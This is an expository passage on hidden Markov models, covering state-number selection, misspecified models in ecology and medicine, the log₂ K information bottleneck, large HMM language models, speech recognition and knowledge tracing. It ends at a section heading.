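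The likelihood alone cannot determine the number of states. A model with K + 1 states can reproduce any model with K states by never visiting the extra one, so adding a state never lowers the maximum likelihood. The usual solution is to subtract from the maximum log-likelihood a penalty that grows with the number of parameters. With too few states, the loss in log-likelihood grows in proportion to the amount of data, so a penalty that grows more slowly will eventually be too small to exclude the missing states. To rule out unnecessary states, the penalty must also exceed the log-likelihood gained when they fit noise.

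Gassiat and Stéphane Boucheron proved in 2003 that, with suitable penalties, the estimated number of states converges to the true number as the data grow, for HMMs with finitely many possible observations. Their method doesn't require setting an upper limit on the number of states in advance. They also found that the probability of choosing too few states can fall exponentially with the amount of data, whereas for most HMMs the probability of choosing too many falls more slowly. Luc Lehéricy proved in 2019 that the number can be estimated consistently without assuming a shape for the emission distributions. Like the other consistency theorems, these results assume that an HMM with finitely many states produced the data.

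A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, is half the number of free parameters times the logarithm of n. In the earlier example of two equally common states at −0.25 and 0.25, going from one state to two adds four parameters (a centre, an initial probability and two transition probabilities), so the penalty rises by 2 log n. If the process draws each state independently, the second state adds only about 0.0009 per observation to the log-likelihood. With 10,000 observations, the gain is about 9 and the added penalty about 18, so the criterion selects one state. It selects two only after roughly 20,000 observations. Even then, the data could hardly distinguish an equal split between the states from the rival model's split of 20 to 80.

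## When fitted states do not match the expert's concepts

The consistency theorems assume that an HMM produced the data. Douc and Moulines (2012) write in *Asymptotic properties of the maximum likelihood estimation in misspecified hidden Markov models* that "misspecified models are the rule" in the usual applications. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the data. For example, a basic HMM does not account for the effect of time of day on an animal's movements or of medication on a patient's symptoms. The fitted states can then represent something other than the expert's concepts, and more data will not correct this.

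### Maximum likelihood finds the closest model

If no HMM in the family matches the true process, the maximum likelihood estimator approaches the one closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average amount by which the log probability of each observation, given the past, is higher under the true process than under the model. It is zero only if the model predicts as well as the true process would.

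Douc and Moulines proved this convergence for a wide class of HMMs. Lehéricy (2018), in *Nonasymptotic control of the MLE for misspecified nonparametric hidden Markov models*, bounded the error for finite data when a penalty also selects the number of states. Apart from a factor slightly above 1, the distance between the fitted model and the truth is at most

the smallest value of (distance of the best model of a given size + penalty for that size) + a remainder of order (log n)⁸ ÷ n

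The main assumptions are that the process behaves the same way throughout and that the influence of its past fades exponentially fast. The process need not have hidden states. With 10,000 observations, (log n)⁸ ÷ n is still about 5,000, so the bound is informative only in the limit of large n, well beyond ordinary dataset sizes.

The distance compares only the probabilities of observations, so the closest model uses its states in whatever way improves prediction. Suppose an animal alternates between resting and feeding, every feeding bout lasts exactly four hours, and hourly observations clearly show which it is doing. A two-state HMM has to give feeding the same probability of ending each hour. The best value is 1/4, which gives the correct average length. But under that model, a quarter of feeding bouts would end after one hour, and the probability of a four-hour bout would be only 0.75³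 × 0.25, or about 0.11.

An HMM can represent the four-hour feeding bout with four states, one for each hour. The states have the same emission distribution, and each leads to the next with certainty, so the model gives the four-hour bout a probability of 1. This model is closer to the truth than the two-state model and has a higher likelihood. But a biologist who took each state for a separate behaviour would count feeding as four behaviours.

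### How neglected structure turns into extra states

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, measured how often this happens. They simulated an animal's step lengths, the distances between successive location fixes. The animal had a slow behaviour with a mean step length of 0.5 and a fast one with a mean of 4, and it switched between them with probability 0.1 at each time step. In each of seven scenarios, they changed one detail that a basic HMM ignores. For each, they generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations and fitted basic HMMs with two to five states, using 150 random starting points per fit to avoid local optima.

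They then applied three selection criteria. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) from the previous section subtracts about 4.3 per parameter at this sample size. The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) has the same penalty as BIC but replaces the likelihood with the joint probability of the observations and the most likely path, which favours states that are easy to tell apart. The table shows how many times out of 100 datasets each criterion correctly selected two states.

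| Neglected detail | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent of the steps are outliers | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Steps in one state have a heavier tail than the model allows | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Individuals differ in their fast steps | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| Time spent in one state is not geometric | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching is rarer just after a switch | 0 | 2 | 92 |
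| Successive steps within a state are correlated | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| None (the model is correct) | 37 | 100 | 100 |

The fifth scenario is a milder version of the feeding example. An HMM implies that the time spent in a state follows a geometric distribution, so the most probable duration is always one time step. Pohle and colleagues instead drew the durations of the fast behaviour from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, and BIC selected three states every time. On average, the three-state fits had one fast state and two slow ones, with mean step lengths of 0.54 and 0.47. Judging by their emissions, the two slow states represent the same behaviour. The model duplicated the slow behaviour even though the fast one had the altered durations, so an extra state does not necessarily represent the behaviour that violates the assumption. The assumption also fails for real animals such as beaked whales,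 whose time spent foraging at the bottom of a deep dive is far from geometric.

Missing covariates have a similar effect. When a nocturnal animal's switching probabilities followed the time of day, BIC selected three states in 84 of 100 datasets. Differences between individuals did less harm. When each of ten simulated animals had its own mean for the fast steps, typically between 3 and 5.4, BIC selected the right number of states in 79 datasets and AIC in only three. This BIC result is an exception to Pohle and colleagues' statement that AIC and BIC mostly overestimated the number of states in all seven scenarios. Even when the model was correct, AIC selected too many states in 63 datasets.

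Measuring at two time scales can also produce surplus states. Glennie, Adam and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Markov models: Pitfalls and opportunities in ecology*, discuss HMMs that combine hourly distances with accelerations recorded many times per second. In these models, the animal can change its general behaviour only on the hour. If it actually changes at a quarter past, that hour contains accelerations from both behaviours. They expect that model selection would then favour four fine-scale states, two for the real patterns and two for the overlap, though they did not run the selection.

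ICL's good results in the table depend on how different the two behaviours were. In two further simulations, each with 100 datasets, three overlapping states and a correct model, ICL selected only two states in 64 and 62 datasets, while BIC selected all three in 98 and 100. Resting and foraging animals both cover little ground, so ICL, which favours clearly separated states, could merge the two behaviours.

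### A muskox with three states or nine

Pohle and colleagues also fitted HMMs to 25,103 hourly locations of one female muskox in east Greenland. From earlier research they expected three or four behaviours, and the three-state model matched this well. In one state the animal hardly moved, in another it moved about 59 metres an hour with many turns, and in the third it moved about 286 metres an hour in a fairly constant direction. These states look like resting, foraging and travelling.

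When Pohle and colleagues added a fourth state to their model of muskox movement, it separated out long-distance travel, which took up 6 per cent of the time. The biologists doubted that this was a separate behaviour for muskoxen in that area. The five-state model had two nearly motionless states, with mean hourly steps of 3.4 and 10.8 metres. The collar's location error is about 10 metres, so the difference between these two states may only reflect how the error varies over time. Yet both AIC and BIC were better with five states than with four, and they kept improving up to nine, the most states tried.

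BIC behaves this way because each state added to a misspecified model improves the fit. The fifth state raised the log-likelihood by about 324, or 0.013 per observation, while BIC's penalty for its 13 extra parameters was 66. At the same gain per observation, BIC would have preferred four states to five if the collar had recorded for less than about six months. The selected number of states therefore depends on the length of the record as well as on the muskox's behaviour.

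Pohle and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure that relies on judgment:

1. Decide in advance which numbers of states are plausible.
2. Fit each model and inspect its emission distributions and most likely paths.
3. Check what each model fails to fit. For the muskox, the errors of every model followed a daily rhythm.
4. Use the selection criteria as a guide to how much each added state improves the fit.
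5. Choose in the light of these results, expert knowledge and the purpose of the study.
6. If several models remain equally suitable, report them all.

For the muskox, they accept either three or four states. If the aim were to forecast its movements, they would accept a larger model whose states have no clear interpretation.

This is sensible advice, but following it makes a match between states and concepts less informative. A biologist who considers only models with two to five states, and drops those that make no biological sense, will usually end up with recognizable behaviours. Because the selection favours this result, the match needs support from evidence that wasn't used to choose the model.

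### How researchers name and check disease states

More such checks are possible in medicine, because patients have diagnoses, clinical stages and dates of death. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that gradually impairs movement, thinking and behaviour. *Data-driven Huntington's disease progression modelling and estimation of societal cost* (Pollard, Greetham and colleagues, 2024) fits an HMM to records of 25,550 participants in Enroll-HD, an observational study. Visits were irregular, so the paper uses a continuous-time HMM, in which the state can change at any moment. The observations are two numbers per visit, condensed from 12 test scores.

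To choose the number of states, Pollard and colleagues fitted models to four fifths of the data, computed the likelihood of the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. The best model had five states, consisting of four living states and death. They numbered the living states and described them by the original test scores. Cognitive test scores fall clearly between states 1 and 2, while the functional score that clinicians use to stage the disease hardly changes. The move from state 2 to state 3 roughly coincides with the onset of movement symptoms.

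They checked the states in three ways, none of which is fully independent of the model:

- **Comparison with clinical stages.** Most patients in a given stage of a recent staging system fell into one or two neighbouring states. However, that system uses some of the same measurements as the model, including the motor score and a test of matching symbols to digits.
- **A second data release.** The model had the same number of states and similar durations when fitted to the 2018 release, with about 16,000 participants, and to the 2022 release. The two are snapshots of one growing study, and Pollard and colleagues say they cannot confirm that the result would hold in other datasets.
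- **Plausible durations.** The living states last 23.6, 17.6, 12.7 and 11.4 years on average. But the data recorded a death for only about 5 per cent of patients, so the researchers added upper limits on the age at death, chosen to give the average of 63.9 years found in Norway. The total of 65.3 years is therefore largely built in.

The average patient contributed 2.9 usable visits over 2.35 years, a small fraction of the duration of even the shortest state. The model therefore has to combine short records from many patients into a single course of disease, using its assumptions about how long states last.

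An earlier HMM for the same disease, from *A probabilistic disease progression modeling approach* (Sun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), had nine states. Sun and colleagues used data from several studies and kept three summary scores for each of three groups of symptoms. Their model allowed patients to skip states and had no state for death. Pollard and colleagues list these differences without determining which matters. They describe Huntington's as "essentially a continuum of degeneration", in which case there is no true number of states for either model to find. Both models place a cognitive decline early in the disease, and this agreement is better evidence than either model's number of states.

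Severson and colleagues modelled Parkinson's disease using data from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative. According to *Longitudinal voice biomarker trajectory modelling for Parkinson's disease severity* (2026), they first separated out the variation of interest with another latent variable model and then fitted a personalized HMM. Patients did not pass through the states in one fixed order, and their courses overlapped, so the states could be informative without forming the sequence of stages that a clinician might expect. Because of these findings, the 2026 paper predicts a continuous severity score instead of discrete stages.

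*Progression of type 1 diabetes from latency to symptomatic disease* (2022) used a stricter design. It fitted HMMs to people's ages and to whether they had each of three antibodies associated with the disease, trying every number of states from 2 to 20 on 100 random splits of the participants each. It left diagnoses out of the fitting and related the states to other study variables only afterwards. If people in one state go on to develop diabetes far more often than those in another, the fitting procedure cannot have produced that difference.

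### Hidden states in a language model's reliability

HMMs have also been used to study AI systems. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) examine whether a language model's errors come in runs during a long conversation. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a series of questions without clearing the conversation, and recorded whether each answer was right. The reasoning questions came from two reading-comprehension datasets and the coding questions from two programming datasets. In their HMM, the hidden state represents the condition of the conversation, and each state has its own success rates.

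The researchers fitted HMMs to the first 70 per cent of each sequence and scored them by the log-probability they assigned to the rest. A one-state model, which treats the answers as independent of one another, scored best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. For Claude's reasoning, the scores for one to four states were −72.427, −72.228, −72.215 and −72.212. The researchers chose three states as a compromise between fit and complexity, and warn that the choice "should not be interpreted as identifying the true number" of states. They add that the states are statistical constructs, not internal states of the language model.

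The scores give little reason to believe in the three fitted states, although the states are easy to describe. Claude answers correctly 95 per cent of the time in one, 66 per cent in another and 16 per cent in the third, and the states last about 45, 21 and 16 questions on average. One could call them "focused", "slipping" and "lost". But the difference of 0.212 means that the three-state model made the held-out answers only 1.24 times as probable as the model with no hidden states did. When the researchers simulated data from an HMM with persistent states, the HMM beat a model with independent answers by 21.

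From the HMM's wider intervals, the paper mainly concludes that assuming independence makes reliability estimates overconfident. Two of its controls weaken that conclusion. Shuffling Claude's reasoning answers should destroy any runs of errors, yet the three-state model's 95 per cent interval was about as wide after shuffling (0.228) as before (0.218). On simulated answers that were truly independent, the HMM's interval was 0.146 wide, compared with 0.026 for the independent model, so fitting three states widens the interval even when the data have no hidden states.

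### Semantic alignment as a requirement

The word "interpretable" often covers two separate properties. *Position: Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) calls the lack of these structural and semantic opacity. A model is structurally opaque if people cannot follow its computations, and semantically opaque if those computations do not use variables that experts recognize. The HMM with four feeding states is semantically opaque but not structurally opaque.

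De Felice and colleagues discuss neural networks for sequences of measurements. In their example, a network predicts equipment failure from temperature readings, while the engineer thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear. They ask that such a network be semantically aligned, meaning that it meets two requirements. First, its internal variables must equal the expert's concepts, given the data so far, and must still equal them when the model projects them forward in time. Second, the relations between the variables must stay within limits set by the expert, for example that more thermal stress never means less wear.

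An HMM easily meets the second requirement, since the modeller can forbid transitions. The first is harder to meet. Unsupervised fitting does not tie states to concepts, so De Felice and colleagues would call any match incidental. Their definition is also too strict for an HMM because it requires the observations to determine the concept with certainty, and a few answers cannot do that for a student's mastery. A workable version would test the probabilities in the belief state. For example, about 80 per cent of the students to whom the model gives an 80 per cent probability of mastery should show the skill on an independent test.

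De Felice and colleagues maintain that semantic alignment can make a model interpretable without compromising accuracy. This is plausible where experts already know what matters, but doubtful where the data contain patterns they have not named. The design extends networks that first estimate a set of named concepts and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. This loses no accuracy if the concepts contain everything in the data that bears on the outcome. But if rapid swings in temperature also cause failures and none of the engineer's concepts records them, the constrained network will miss those failures, while an unconstrained one may not.

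### Repairs and what they cost

The most direct repair is to add the neglected structure to the model. A hidden semi-Markov model replaces the geometric distribution of each state's durations with another, such as a Poisson distribution. This can require as few parameters as before, but it takes more computation, which must account for how long the process has been in its current state. The model can be fitted by expanding each state into a row of sub-states with a shared emission distribution, as in the feeding example. Two behaviours with durations of up to 20 hours require 40 sub-states. Unlike with the spurious states, the modeller specifies in advance which sub-states belong together, so the expert still sees two behaviours.

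Transition probabilities can depend on covariates such as the time of day. Severson and colleagues modelled Parkinson's disease with an input-output HMM, in which measured inputs can influence the process. *Mixture of Input-Output Hidden Markov Models for Heterogeneous Disease Progression Modeling* (2022) combines several such models to allow for different kinds of patient. However, someone has to know which inputs matter and measure them, and the single transition matrix becomes a family of matrices, which is harder to check.

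Differences between individuals are harder to handle. One approach lets each individual's emission distributions vary around those of the population, but Glennie and colleagues found that this can make the states harder to tell apart. They fitted a three-state model to the movements of garter snakes. The states were distinct for the population, but the first two overlapped heavily for several snakes. They could not tell whether these snakes really behaved differently, the model had overfitted, or there was too little data to determine the individual parameters. Even a correct model of this type may fail to recover the true parameter values.

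It is safer to let individuals differ in ways that don't change what the states mean. *Decomposing heterogeneity in disease progression speeds and pathways* (2026) does this for the motor neurone disease ALS. All patients share the same states, and each has a personal speed that multiplies every transition rate. The researchers call the discrete states a "pragmatic and clinically interpretable choice", made because there is no established model of the continuous disease burden. Each of these repairs is usually feasible alone, but real data tend to break several assumptions at once, and Pohle and colleagues consider combining several repairs generally infeasible.

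Another repair is to label some of the states. If biologists have watched the animal for a few hours, or a student has taken a separate test of the skill, the forward and backward passes can drop every history that contradicts those labels. If a separate test showed that the student who answered wrong, right, right had the skill at question 2, only two of the four histories would remain, and the probability that the student had the skill from the start would rise from 28 to 36 per cent. Such labels tie a state directly to a concept, but they are expensive and, for wild animals, often impossible to get. A few labels may also have little effect on the fit when there are thousands of unlabelled observations.

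Hughes, Weiner and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models*, address this imbalance for the case where each record comes with an outcome to predict, such as whether a treatment worked. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats the outcome as one more observation. In a medical record with hundreds of entries, the outcome barely influences the fit, and the hidden variables describe common conditions that may be unrelated to it. Counting the outcome many times does not solve the problem, because training still uses the outcome to estimate the hidden variables, but the outcome is unknown when the model has to predict it.

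Their method looks for the model that describes the data best among those that predict the outcome well enough. In practice, it maximizes

log P(data) + λ × log P(outcome | data)

where the second term uses only the data to infer the hidden variables. A λ of 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, and a larger λ gives more weight to prediction. Records without an outcome still contribute to the first term. If the model were correct, both terms would be highest at the true parameters, given enough data, and the choice of λ would hardly matter. It matters because the model is wrong, and λ decides which of its errors to reduce.

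The modeller must choose λ and accept a somewhat worse description of the data. The resulting states are also tied to the outcome rather than the expert's concept, so they help with interpretation only if the two are closely related. Hughes and colleagues report predictions competitive with logistic regression on medical records and text sentiment, with topics that people could still interpret. They tested mixture and topic models, which have no sequence of states, and mention HMMs only as a possible extension.

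## How much of the past a small set of states can carry

HMMs with few states are the easiest to read, but they can use very little of the past. Earlier observations affect a forecast only through what they reveal about the present state. With two states, even a thousand observations can provide at most one bit of information about what comes next, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. That may be nearly all there is to know about a student's mastery of one skill, but it is far too little for predicting text.

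### Why K states carry at most log₂ K bits

The mutual information I(A; B) is the average number of bits by which learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about A itself. Let S be the present state of an HMM, let the past be all observations up to now, and let the future be all later ones. Then

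I(past; future) ≤ I(past; S and future)

= I(past; S) + I(past; future | S)

= I(past; S) ≤ H(S) ≤ log₂ K

The first line holds because the past carries at least as much information about the state and the future together as about the future alone. The term I(past; future | S) is zero because, in an HMM, past and future are independent given the present state. The information the past carries about S cannot exceed the uncertainty in S, which is at most log₂ K bits, reached when all K values are equally likely.

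For BKT, the limit is 1 bit. With the worked example's parameters, a student's first answer gives about 0.12 bits of information about the second. The limit can be much lower than log₂ K, because H(S) depends on how often each state occurs. If a process spends 99 per cent of its time in one of two states, H(S) is 0.08 bits.

Lin and Eisner (2018), in *Neural Particle Smoothing for Sampling from Conditional Sequence Models*, call the state a bottleneck. The bottleneck remains even when the forecast uses the belief state, whose K probabilities can record many details of the past. The forecast is always a weighted average of the same K forecasts, one per state, so those details matter only as evidence about which state the process is in.

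An HMM can carry only a limited amount of information about the past, but it can carry it indefinitely. BKT rules out forgetting, for example, so its one bit is never lost. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) shows that if the data come from an HMM with K states, a predictor that uses only the last log₂ K ÷ ε observations comes within ε bits of the best possible forecast on average, however long the process retains information. Whenever such a predictor does badly, the unexpected observation provides information about the past, and there are at most log₂ K bits of it to learn.

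For two states and an error of 0.1 bits, ten observations are enough to make a forecast. If each observation is a right or wrong answer, a table with a forecast for every possible run of ten has 1,024 rows, which a large dataset could fill. If each observation is a word from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would have 10⁴⁰ rows.

Sharan and colleagues also warn that some processes whose past and future share little information still need exponentially more memory than that amount suggests. If the past and future share I bits, the process needs at least 2^I states, and possibly many more.

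### Thirty facts need a billion states

Suppose a detective story establishes 30 independent facts, such as whether the door was locked and whether the butler can drive, and each affects something later. An HMM needs a separate state for every combination, so n facts take 2ⁿ states. Thirty facts take about 1.07 billion states and a transition matrix with about 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix would fill 4.6 million terabytes. As Lin and Eisner point out, training would also require enough data to estimate all those probabilities.

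A vector can store the same facts in 30 numbers, one per fact. Another 30 facts take another 30 numbers, whereas the HMM needs the square of its original number of states. A vector's capacity is also limited, because computers store numbers with finite precision, but it grows in proportion to the vector's length, while an HMM's capacity grows only with the logarithm of its number of states.

Lin and Eisner describe a neural network's vector as a compressed belief state of an enormous HMM. They hope that the belief states that arise in practice lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so that a short list of coordinates can locate them. The network then learns to update the coordinates directly, without anyone needing to know the number of states. However, the update becomes a complicated nonlinear function, and the coordinates can no longer be read as probabilities.

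### Splitting the state into parts

The matrix with 10¹⁸ entries allows any combination of facts to lead to any other. If the facts change independently, nearly all of its entries are redundant. *Factorial Hidden Markov Models* (Ghahramani and Jordan, 1997) therefore uses several parallel hidden chains, each with its own small transition matrix. Thirty chains with two states each have about a billion joint states but only 30 × 4 = 120 transition probabilities. Each observation depends on all the chains.

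BKT for 50 skills is a simple relative of this model. It has 50 chains and 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of mastered skills, but it is still easy to compute because each answer depends on only one skill. When chains share their observations, exact filtering has to keep a probability for every combination of states. For example, suppose a meter measures the combined light of two lamps that we can't see. If it registers the light of one lamp, each lamp may be on with probability one half, but we also know that exactly one is on, which two separate probabilities can't represent.

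For M chains with K states each, Ghahramani and Jordan give an exact algorithm whose work per step grows as M × K^(M+1), compared with K^(2M) for an ordinary HMM with the same joint states. For the 30 facts, this reduces 10¹⁸ operations per step to about 6 × 10¹⁰, which is still too many for most uses, so they turn to approximations. The one they prefer treats the chains as independent given the observations. It runs the forward and backward passes on each chain separately, then adjusts the chains to one another, and repeats until the estimates converge. Fitting with this approximation never reduces a lower bound on the likelihood, but it can reduce the likelihood itself, so it lacks the only guarantee that Baum–Welch offers from any starting point.

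Factorial HMMs resist overfitting better than ordinary HMMs. In one simulation, Ghahramani and Jordan generated 20 short training sequences from a model with five chains of three states each. An ordinary HMM with the equivalent 243 states fitted the training data better than the true model did, but on new data it was worse than the true model by 175 bits per observation, compared with about 4.5 bits for a factorial HMM. On melodies from Bach's chorales, ordinary HMMs predicted best with 30 states and overfitted with more than 40, while factorial HMMs showed no overfitting with up to 1,000 joint states and predicted considerably better.

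Ghahramani and Jordan concede that neither kind of model was easy to interpret musically. Splitting the state into parts reduces the number of parameters, but it doesn't make the parts correspond to key, rhythm or anything else a musician would name. *Products of Hidden Markov Models* (2012) studies another way of distributing the state, which multiplies the probabilities from several HMMs. The chains in this model stay independent given the observations, but computing the exact probability of a sequence becomes intractable.

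### How much information text carries forward

The first half of a sentence narrows down the topic, grammar and people involved in the second half. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) estimated how much information a stretch of text gives about the next stretch of the same length. They had large language models score each stretch with and without the preceding text, and took the difference. The estimate grew as a power of the length over three orders of magnitude, without levelling off. In text generated by an HMM with K hidden states, this information cannot exceed log₂ K bits, however long the stretches are.

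The difference in scores is a proxy that may not equal the true mutual information, as Lufkin and colleagues note, but they found the same pattern with models of two families and several sizes. Earlier estimates of the exponent that they cite range from 0.57 to 0.76. With an exponent of 0.6, adjacent passages ten times as long share about four times as much information. If adjacent passages of 1,000 characters shared only 15 bits, an HMM would need at least 32,768 states for passages of that length and at least about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, for passages of 10,000 characters.

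*L²M* (2025) proves a similar requirement for language models in general. The state in which a model stores the past must grow at least as fast as this shared information. A recurrent network with a fixed-length vector also fails to meet this requirement once the sequence is long enough. A transformer can meet it because it stores vectors for all earlier items.

### Language models with thousands of hidden states

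To test how well an HMM can model text when given many more states, Chiu and Rush (2020) trained one with 32,768 states in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*. They sorted the vocabulary into 128 groups of words that occur in similar contexts, and gave each group 256 states that could produce only that group's words. Once a word is known, only 256 states are possible, so each step takes 256² = 65,536 multiplications instead of about a billion. A neural network generated the transition and emission probabilities, which reduced the number of parameters to learn, but the model was still an HMM with exact inference.

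The usual measure of such models is perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. The table gives results on two standard collections of text.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of five-word sequences | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| HMM with 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | 88.8 | 117.5 |
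| Large, carefully tuned LSTM (2017) | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The HMM was far better than an earlier HMM with 900 states, which had a perplexity of 285 on the Penn Treebank validation data. But the small LSTM beat it with a third of the parameters and a similar amount of computation, and the large LSTM needed about one bit less per word. The HMM's performance kept improving up to 65,536 states, but each doubling helped less than the one before.

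The bound helps explain why. One of 32,768 states can carry at most 15 bits, slightly more than the 13.3 bits needed to identify one word in a vocabulary of 10,000. In this model, 7 of the 15 bits only record which group the current word belongs to. That leaves 8 bits for all the preceding text, and doubling the number of states adds one more bit.

Later work reduced the computation that large HMMs need. *Low-Rank Constraints for Fast Inference in Structured Models* (Chiu, Deng and Rush, 2022) wrote the transition matrix as the product of two narrow matrices, so that each step takes K × N operations instead of K², where K is the number of states and N is the width of the narrow matrices. With 16,384 states and a width of 2,048, the model ran more than three times as fast as an unrestricted HMM and had a lower perplexity (131.8 against 136.8). *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) reduced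 the perplexity to 126.4. The model with word groups reached 119.5 with the same number of states, so perplexity doesn't depend only on the number of states.

*Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these models, an HMM with 524,288 states trained using sparse matrices with a regular structure. In character-level text prediction, it scored 1.57 bits per character, compared with 1.69 for an ordinary HMM with 32,768 states and at most 1.47 for the best neural model in the comparison. Having 16 times as many states as that ordinary HMM lets it carry only four more bits of information about the past. On a large collection of news text, its perplexity was 190, compared with 321 for an ordinary HMM and at most 40 for the neural model.

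These experiments don't isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because the models also differ in how well they train. Perplexity may also make the HMM look better than it is. Sharan and colleagues point out that average error gives a lot of credit for common words such as "the", which a model can guess without remembering much. Transformers have since overtaken the LSTMs in the table, and no leading language model today is an HMM.

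### The history of HMMs in speech recognition

For decades, speech recognizers combined two models. An HMM, whose states each represented part of a speech sound, related the audio to words, and a table of short word sequences showed which words were likely to follow one another. Recurrent networks replaced the word tables first. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) reports that the tables had dominated since the earliest days of large-vocabulary recognition, but that networks had become the state of the art.

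Neural networks replaced the HMM in speech recognition in two steps, illustrated by results on Switchboard, a test set of telephone conversations. In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu trained recognizers on about 300 hours of calls. A conventional HMM got 23.6 per cent of the words wrong. The error fell to 16.1 per cent when a deep neural network supplied the emission probabilities and the HMM's states and transitions were kept. In 2020, Zoltán Tüske and colleagues reached an error of 6.4 per cent with a similar amount of training data and a neural network that had no HMM.

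The drop to 16.1 per cent came from better emission probabilities, so it is not evidence about memory. The drop to 6.4 per cent includes nine years of progress in training methods, which also improved recognizers that kept the HMM. Speech is therefore weaker evidence than text of how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy. Today's leading recognizers are neural networks that turn sound into text directly, while HMMs are still used in tools that match a known transcript to a recording.

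Naming the states of the old recognizers did not make them an accurate account of speech. Ghahramani and Jordan remarked in 1997 that HMMs had proved useful for predicting the speech signal, though researchers did not necessarily believe that speech arises the way an HMM generates it.

### A model with 32,768 states is an HMM that nobody can read

The transition matrix of Chiu and Rush's model has about a billion entries, too many for a person to read. An auditor can still look up the most likely words for any state or trace the path through a single sentence. The word groups are also readable, because Chiu and Rush formed them before training. But the 256 states within each group have no names, and a few hundred states make up only about one per cent of the total.

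The theorems about recovering the true states also stop applying. The rank condition behind the spectral method fails because the model has 32,768 states but only 10,000 words. Two of the identifiability results discussed earlier require a full-rank transition matrix, which the low-rank models don't have. The states are not necessarily arbitrary, but those theorems no longer rule that out.

The readability that people claim for HMMs therefore belongs to small models whose states mean something to a specialist. Adding states to make an HMM predict better may produce a model that is hard to read and still less accurate than a neural network.

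### Which data need few states

A small HMM suits a process whose future depends on its past mainly through one condition with a few possible values, such as whether a machine is sound or worn, or whether an animal is resting, foraging or travelling. These conditions often last a long time, which an HMM can represent by giving each state a high probability of transitioning to itself.

An HMM needs many states when the future depends on several things in combination, or on exact details. If a caller gives a six-digit code that an agent repeats a minute later, an HMM of the call needs at least a million states to predict the repetition. Modeling a student's mastery of 30 skills that support one another takes a similarly large number of states, though a teacher may accept 30 separate models and lose the connections between skills.

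Results on music fall in between. Chiu and colleagues tested HMMs with 2,048 states on four collections, measuring how well each model predicted the notes at every moment. The HMM clearly beat an LSTM on the two collections of shorter pieces, with an average loss (lower is better) of 2.43 against the LSTM's 3.43 on folk tunes and 5.74 against 8.17 on Bach chorales. The LSTM did better on the two collections of longer pieces, with losses of 7.77 against the HMM's 8.51 on one and 7.23 against 7.34 on the other. The best neural model in the comparison beat the HMM on all four.

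## Modelling what students know: a direct test of readable against neural models

For a decade, researchers have fitted HMMs and neural networks to the same records of student answers. A small HMM should do well on these records, because mastery of a single skill is close to yes-or-no. Yet in 2015 Chris Piech and colleagues reported that deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which uses a neural network, beat the best earlier result by 25 per cent on records from Assistments, an online tutor for school mathematics. Later work attributed much of that lead to how the models were scored, the data, and a few restrictions in Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), the HMM approach, that researchers could remove.

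### What the 25 per cent measured

The figure is the AUC, the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the model gave the right answer the higher probability of being correct. Suppose a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the first and third are right. The model ordered three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

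DKT's AUC was 0.86, 25 per cent higher than the best published figure for BKT, 0.69. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so that percentage understates DKT's lead. DKT beat guessing by 0.36, nearly twice BKT's margin of 0.19.

Piech and colleagues also ran BKT themselves and reported an AUC of 0.67. Khajah and colleagues repeated the run in 2016 and got 0.73. They could not establish why, but they came close to 0.67 when they computed a separate AUC for each skill and averaged the results. The code that Piech and colleagues released for DKT instead pools the answers to all skills before forming the pairs.

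Pooling answers across skills raises a model's AUC if its predictions separate easy skills from hard ones. Suppose students get 90 per cent of the questions right on one skill and 50 per cent on another, with equally many questions on each. A model that always predicts 0.9 for the first skill and 0.5 for the second uses no information about individual students. Its AUC is 0.5 within each skill (ties count as half) but 0.74 when the answers are pooled. Averaging by skill also gives a rare skill as much weight as a common one. Pooling one model's answers but averaging the other's AUC by skill would therefore favour the first model. Khajah and colleagues suspect that this happened in 2015, though treating all exercises as a single skill also gave them a figure near 0.67.

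Gervet and colleagues report that Xiong and co-authors found duplicate rows in the public Assistments file, and that the creators of DKT had misunderstood its format. Such duplicates can arise when a question requires two skills and the file lists the answer once under each. A network that processes the rows in order can learn to repeat the previous row's result. BKT doesn't benefit from the duplicates because it assigns them to separate skills.

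On their own version of the 2009 Assistments data, Gervet and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.757 for DKT, about 0.1 lower than the 2015 figure. They also left out students with fewer than ten answers and divided the data differently, so the copies may not explain the whole drop.

### Three additions to BKT

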